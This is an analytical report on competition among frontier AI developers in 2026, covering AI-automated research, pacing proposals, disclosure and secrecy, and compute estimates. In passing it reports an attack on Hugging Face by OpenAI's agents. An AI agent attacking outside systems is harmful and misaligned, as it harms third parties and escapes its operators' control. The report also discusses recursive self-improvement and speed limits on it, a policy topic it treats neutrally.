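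The speed-up may have begun well before the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI has the same ambition and says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Its researchers increasingly use coding agents. But OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, so automation doesn't guarantee uninterrupted progress. No outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI comparable to METR's.

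Google's best-known example, AlphaEvolve, is older. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to computer programs, automated tests score them, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. These gains were small, but they came from models much weaker than Gemini 4, so they are weak evidence of how much of Google's research AI does now.

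### The case that a leader could lock in its position

A developer with a clearly better research model than anyone else's can run many copies of it, use them to improve the next model, and start the following round with a larger advantage. Hiring researchers away from the leader is now one of the main ways methods spread to rivals. It will become less useful if more of a company's expertise ends up in its models and less in its employees, because a rival cannot hire the leader's model.

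The leader could also keep its best model private. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and they may not learn that a new method works. The Indian Express reports that METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A company that used such models internally for longer could increase its underlying lead while its lead in released models stayed the same or disappeared. It would lose some revenue, though perhaps only for a short time.

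Faster progress widens the capability gap even if a follower's lag in months stays the same. A follower five months behind is about six ECI points behind at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. If everyone improves twice as fast and the follower still needs five months to reproduce each advance, it will be nearly 12 points behind, and the leader's customers will have access to a much better model.

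Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Less than a year of rapid growth is a weak basis for those dates. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

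### Why the lead might still not last

Rivals are automating their research too, so automation extends a developer's lead only to the extent that its models help research more than its rivals' models do. In late 2026, several companies had models of similar overall ability, so the difference between their AI research assistants was probably much smaller than the difference between having one and not having one. If two companies both work twice as fast and neither has a much better assistant, they will overtake each other more often.

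Research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt's post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes the researchers four times as productive but compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute also grows fourfold, progress speeds up by a factor of four. Without the extra compute, many of the new ideas have to wait for a test. (By the same formula, staff who really were 12 times as productive would make progress nearly four times as fast without any more compute. That is above even the top of METR's range, and is another reason to doubt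 the polls.)

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. His argument is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can spend more on experiments without training larger models. However, he had to infer how much research compute Anthropic added, and METR saw internal data that he did not.

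If he is right, a better research model is a less secure advantage, because a rival with more chips can partly compensate. OpenAI used almost one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. If both companies devoted the same share of it to research, Anthropic would have needed about 36% more effective labour than OpenAI to progress at the same rate. Better AI assistants could plausibly give a company that advantage, but it would not be enough to carry the company far ahead of a competitor with more compute.

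Results can also leak through staff, publications and released models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had withheld details of its recent speed-up partly because they might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests that keeping the details secret will slow imitation and that a leak would speed it up.

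Automation could make imitation easier too. Reproducing a known result is a well-specified task, the kind on which AI is improving fastest. A follower that knows a method works can set thousands of agents to look for it and can check when they have succeeded. In the simple model, automating research might therefore raise both *a* and *b*. The leader would benefit most when outsiders could not easily recognise its important discoveries, and least when its released model gave rivals a clear target.

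A lasting lead for one company is therefore more likely than it was a year ago, but there is no good evidence yet that one has begun. Such a lead would show up as a growing gap on several broad measures over at least two or three generations of models, which the other leading companies couldn't close even after their own major releases. Anthropic's improvement in 2026 doesn't meet that test.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

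Agreements between companies or governments could affect leads as much as technology does. On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He does not propose to stop training, but says that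 a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would directly restrain the feedback that might make a lead grow. He also acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company believes that leading gives it more influence over others' safety practices, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

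On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

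Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Developers could calculate every model's perplexity on the same hidden text, but they would need to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

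Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That seems right, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the limit could keep improving its agents, and the lead would go to whichever company was best at post-training.

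### Would limits compress leads or freeze them?

That depends on what the rule restricts. Suppose a leader is four ECI points ahead of its closest rival, and each would normally gain 14 points a year. The table shows the gap after six months under five rules, ignoring release dates.

| Rule | Gap between released models | Gap between what each can build |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 points | 4 points |
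| Nobody may build or release anything above the leader's present level | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody may release anything above the leader's present level | 0 | 4 points |
| Both must work at half speed | 4 points | 4 points |
| Only the leader must work at half speed | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

A ceiling on capability narrows a lead, because the follower keeps improving until it reaches the ceiling too. OpenAI's proposal would have this effect if the ceiling stayed in place long enough. When the laboratories raised it, the first developer to convince the others that its safeguards were adequate would have the advantage, so a company might get ahead by being better at safety.

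If every developer is held to the same speed limit, the gap between them stays the same in points but grows in months. At 14 points a year, a four-point lead amounts to about three and a half months. At seven points a year, it amounts to almost seven months, so the company in front when the rule began would stay there for longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's call for a slowdown came from the head of the company that was winning the race. Anthropic would have more to gain from a rule that preserves its lead than from one that shrinks it, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

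A limit on releases would be the hardest for outsiders to interpret. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Every public ranking could then show a tie while one company moved far ahead internally. That company could also use its best model for research, so a rule meant to slow the race might help make its lead last.

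### How many developers would have to join?

An agreement has to include every developer that could pass the limit while it is in force. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all supported some form of pacing by November. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, which is not a promise to slow down. Meta was only about two months behind the leader in April 2026, so a strict limit that did not cover Meta might last only a couple of months.

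A longer slowdown would require Chinese developers to join the agreement. Estimates of their lag in the second half of 2026 range from about five to ten months. If the lag is nine months and the American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in nine months. If the Americans worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, and Chinese companies would catch up in 18 months. In both cases the Americans would have delayed their own progress by nine months. They can spread the delay over more time, but they can't make it longer than their lead unless the Chinese companies slow down too.

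Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. On these figures, American companies couldn't gain that much time alone and keep their lead. He seems aware of this, because he also wants tighter controls on chips, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These would slow the followers and give the leaders more time. Followers would probably also slow down a little if the leaders published fewer advances for them to copy.

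Chinese developers have less reason to join an agreement that comes with tighter restrictions on them, particularly if it preserves a gap they expect to close. A common ceiling would appeal to them more than a common speed limit, since it would let them catch up. But it would also end the American lead that Amodei wants to protect, so the American government would have less reason to support it. Leaving out even one capable Chinese company would be risky, because if it published the weights of a model above the limit, developers everywhere could build on that model.

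## How much can outsiders tell when training methods are secret?

Anyone with an account can test a released model, so outsiders can tell fairly well which model is best at a given task. It is much harder to tell why, because the leading companies publish little about how they make their models.

AI developers used to publish more about their models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had published the size of the original PaLM in 2022.

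### What the companies withhold

| Usually secret | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model size | What the model costs to run |
| Training compute | How much of its quality came from spending more |
| Training data | Whether a rival could get similar data, and whether test questions leaked into it |
| Reinforcement learning methods | Whether a rival could reproduce the gains |
| Failed training runs | What the model really cost, and how far luck helped |
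| Unreleased models | Who has the underlying lead |

Developers of open-weight models reveal a model's size, since anyone who downloads it can count its parameters. They are less open about other details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for its training data.

Companies that keep their methods secret can still publish a great deal about how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April, runs to about 245 pages, mostly about safety tests and the model's behaviour, but only about a page describes the training data and process. Anthropic says it used public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, removed duplicates, and then did substantial post-training. Competitors, and researchers trying to explain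 why the model was so good, would learn almost nothing from this.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The table shows the nine that are also among the main developers of frontier models. Its last column covers nine questions about computing, such as how much compute the final training run took and how many chips the company used.

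| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Computing questions answered, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 11% |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 44% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 22% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 11% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0% |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 11% |

IBM came first with 95 points, followed by two smaller companies, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The image company Midjourney tied with xAI for last place. These scores are for models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, but they seem to be the latest available, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting them in October 2026.

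For questions about the lead, the computing column matters more than the total. Anthropic earned many of its 46 points for publishing information such as usage policies and safety tests, and none for computing. Google scored 11% for computing because it gave one answer out of nine, that it trained Gemini in its own data centres.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from harder questions. Of the 100 questions, only nine stayed exactly the same, and 55 were new. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers complained.

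One change that Wan and colleagues count as a step back may have helped outsiders. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total chip time, 7.38 million hours on H100s, but not the number of chips. Total chip time is more useful than the number of chips for estimating compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, it comes to about 10²⁵ operations, which is probably right to within a factor of two or so.

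Companies have also become less willing to take part in transparency surveys. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers compiled the information on Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI themselves, which tends to lower a company's score because they can only use what is public. Anthropic still scored 11 points higher than OpenAI, which did submit a report, so its advantage is probably real. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questions for its 2026 safety ranking, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

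Wan and colleagues argue that the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a company's choice. This argument is less convincing for frontier companies. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. IBM's model had eight billion parameters and cost about $10 million to make, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM could publish these figures at little risk because no leading developer needs to copy its model. OpenAI would give up more by publishing the same figures for GPT-5.

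### The companies' reasons

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 items, saying it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It was concerned that people who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them, and that competitors could combine its compute and parameter figures to work out how it trains models.

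Google is right that rivals can learn more from the numbers together than separately. Anyone who knows a model's training compute and active parameters can rearrange the rule of thumb for training compute to estimate how many tokens the developer trained it on. A rival that did this for Gemini would know how Google balances model size against the amount of data, and could skip some of the experiments needed to find a good balance.

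Disclosing the compute figure alone would reveal much less. A company that knew exactly how much compute GPT-5 took would know roughly what to spend, but it would still have to choose the data and build the tasks for reinforcement learning. The figure also loses its commercial value quickly, because newer models soon replace the leading ones. If developers published their compute figures a year late, rivals would gain very little, and researchers could check their own estimates.

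The commercial case for secrecy is much stronger for reinforcement learning methods and failed experiments. A rival that learned which ideas had worked and which had failed could start using the first group at once and save a lot of compute by not testing the second. A company has little obvious reason to share this information voluntarily.

Developers also keep their training data secret to avoid lawsuits, though that is no reason for the public to want secrecy. A developer that lists the books it trained on may give evidence to authors who want to sue it, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

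Security is a good reason to hide some details, such as how to get around a safeguard, but not everything related to security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this with little or no loss of security.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. None of the reasons above explains this important omission. Rivals could do little with the information, but it would help everyone else judge the scores that companies advertise.

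### What a missing number does to a comparison

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 149.73 and 150.00. Epoch AI estimates that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4 Pro and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, so DeepSeek appears to have nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the compute.

The two estimates are not equally good. Epoch AI rates the figure for V4 Pro as likely and the one for GPT-5 as speculative. V4 Pro's weights are public, so outsiders know at least how large it is, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or the number of tokens it used. Suppose the GPT-5 figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. (An estimate marked as speculative could be further off than that.)

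GPT-5 also came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. At that rate, a typical developer would have needed about 2.2 times less compute after eight and a half months (3^(8.5/12)). The last column removes that part of the difference.

| GPT-5's actual compute | Compute ratio, GPT-5 to V4 Pro | Ratio after allowing for the later date |
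|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 9 |

DeepSeek's methods could therefore have been no better than OpenAI's, or about nine times as efficient. If the two companies' methods are about equally efficient, a shortage of chips will keep DeepSeek well behind. If DeepSeek's are close to nine times as efficient, it could nearly match a rival with nine times as much compute, and American chip controls would do much less to protect the lead.

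The benchmark scores add more uncertainty. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold while the frontier gains 14 points, which is Epoch AI's figure for a year. Each ECI point then corresponds to about 19% more effective compute. If V4 Pro's score is three points too high because DeepSeek trained for well-known benchmarks, the middle estimate falls from 3.1 to 1.8.

Even if outsiders knew the exact ratio, they wouldn't know where the efficiency came from. DeepSeek could have saved compute by finding better methods, which might help it overtake OpenAI. It could also have saved compute by training on answers from American models, which would help it follow OpenAI but would be much less useful for overtaking it.

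Mertens and colleagues' estimate of each developer's "secret sauce" has the same weakness, because they calculate compute from parameters and tokens. For newer models, outsiders often can't make even a rough comparison. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data include no compute figures for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, the two highest-scoring models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models outsiders can't test

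According to the system card, Anthropic began letting its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Throughout the six weeks between those dates, OpenAI led the ECI, first with GPT-5.3 Codex and then with GPT-5.4 Pro. Ordinary customers had no comparable model until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, 15 weeks after its staff got wide access to Mythos Preview.

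Outsiders tried to estimate Mythos Preview's lead, mostly from test results that Anthropic, its partners and government testers had published. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index similar to the ECI and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it.

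Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. The evidence on finding new ones was less clear. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools.

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview came from confusion over versions. Some early tests used a version from partway through development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Partners received a much better version in April. *How good is Mythos?* looked at a narrower set of hacking challenges and estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were only about two months ahead of the earlier trend.

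It was even harder to judge the model's general ability. Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for it in the spring, and outside estimates put it roughly on trend, according to Todd. Anthropic's own version of the index suggested that the company had made about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic published those results only as a plot, so the values in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* were read off the plot. The company's index also relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and a technical summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, warns that the company's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

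Anthropic's released models did not show the jump. On the company's own index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could buy from 16 April, was only one point above the line. Someone who followed the public rankings that month would have concluded that Anthropic was improving at its usual speed and was slightly behind OpenAI.

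That conclusion was probably wrong about the underlying lead, though perhaps only briefly. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, and Epoch AI scored it level with Fable 5 in mid-2026. So if Anthropic was ahead in general ability, OpenAI caught up within about two months of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview. The gap was probably shorter than that, since the February version of Mythos Preview was weaker and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 Pro internally before releasing it. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's lead was larger and lasted longer.

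Outsiders can also detect an unreleased model through its effects. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview came out. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were also searching much harder. And outsiders could link the spike to the model only because Anthropic had announced it. A company that kept its best model for its own research would leave no such evidence, so Mythos Preview is probably an unusually easy case.

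Outsiders still can't tell why Mythos Preview was so much better. Anthropic attributes the model's above-trend gains to factors other than AI speeding up the company's research. Anthropic may have used a much larger training run. The model's price, about five times that of Opus 4.6, is weak evidence for this. If so, a rival with enough chips could do the same, and Anthropic could not easily repeat the jump every few months. Or Anthropic may have found a better way to train agents, which would be harder to copy and could keep producing gains. Anthropic's models had also been slightly behind on the ECI, so part of the jump may have been catching up. Each explanation implies a different forecast of who will lead next, and outsiders can't determine which one is right by testing the finished model.

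### What financial filings reveal

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose what it earns and spends, and investors can sue if the figures are false. Anthropic's filing shows that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025 was 1.19 million. The calculation is rough because the prices Anthropic pays vary by contract, but outsiders can use it to check other estimates.

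Filings can help outsiders judge which companies have enough money and computing power to keep competing. They contain little about individual models, because a company doesn't have to report separately what it spends on research, training runs and serving customers. Google and Meta report results for their whole groups, so their accounts reveal less about their AI laboratories than Anthropic's do.

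### What the new laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to publish a model's size, its training methods or the exact amount of compute used.

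These laws could reveal whether a company thinks its model has reached a dangerous level of capability. California also requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may therefore learn about an important unreleased model before the public does, although the summaries don't have to compare it with other companies' models.

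The Californian law could also lead companies to reveal a minimum for a model's compute by accident. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so confirming that it covers a model confirms that the model passed that threshold. If outsiders had known whether GPT-5 passed it, they could have told whether the simple ratio in the comparison with DeepSeek was more or less than ten.

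EU law requires developers that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, and regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores in later editions of their index. The summaries may show whether a developer depends on data that rivals can't get, but they won't show how the developer used that data to build a better model.

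### What chips, power and job adverts can show

Large data centres are hard to hide. Analysts can find them in satellite images and building permits, and estimate from the power supply how many chips they hold. If a site has 100 megawatts and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site can run about 70,000 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than three times the estimate for training GPT-5.

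This method is good for judging who will have the most computing power a year from now, because a large site takes a long time to build. It gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, but it can't show whether the chips are training a new model, running thousands of small experiments or running models for customers. A company can also own a very large data centre and rent it to a competitor, as xAI has done.

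Job adverts are weaker evidence. If a company advertises for people to design reinforcement learning tasks, it is working on reinforcement learning, but so is every other frontier developer. Adverts are more useful for spotting a change of direction, such as when a company that has always rented its chips starts hiring chip designers. Adverts might show what a developer is trying to do next, but not whether it is succeeding.

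### Evaluators with inside access

METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a trusted outsider can make up for secrecy. METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR doesn't sell AI models, so its conclusion is worth a lot more than a company's own word, but the public can't check how METR reached it.

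METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Other researchers could have judged which estimate was closer if Anthropic had published how much research compute it had added.

An evaluator with access to one company can tell whether its unreleased models are far ahead of its released ones. To find out which company leads, the evaluator would have to run the same private tests on the best internal models at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at about the same time. Publishing only the scores would reveal the size of the gap but not the methods behind it.

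The companies might refuse even this comparison, because it would give the last-place company's investors bad news and show the leader's rivals how far behind they were. Amodei's promise to let evaluators in covers only Anthropic, and a comparison would need other companies to take part.
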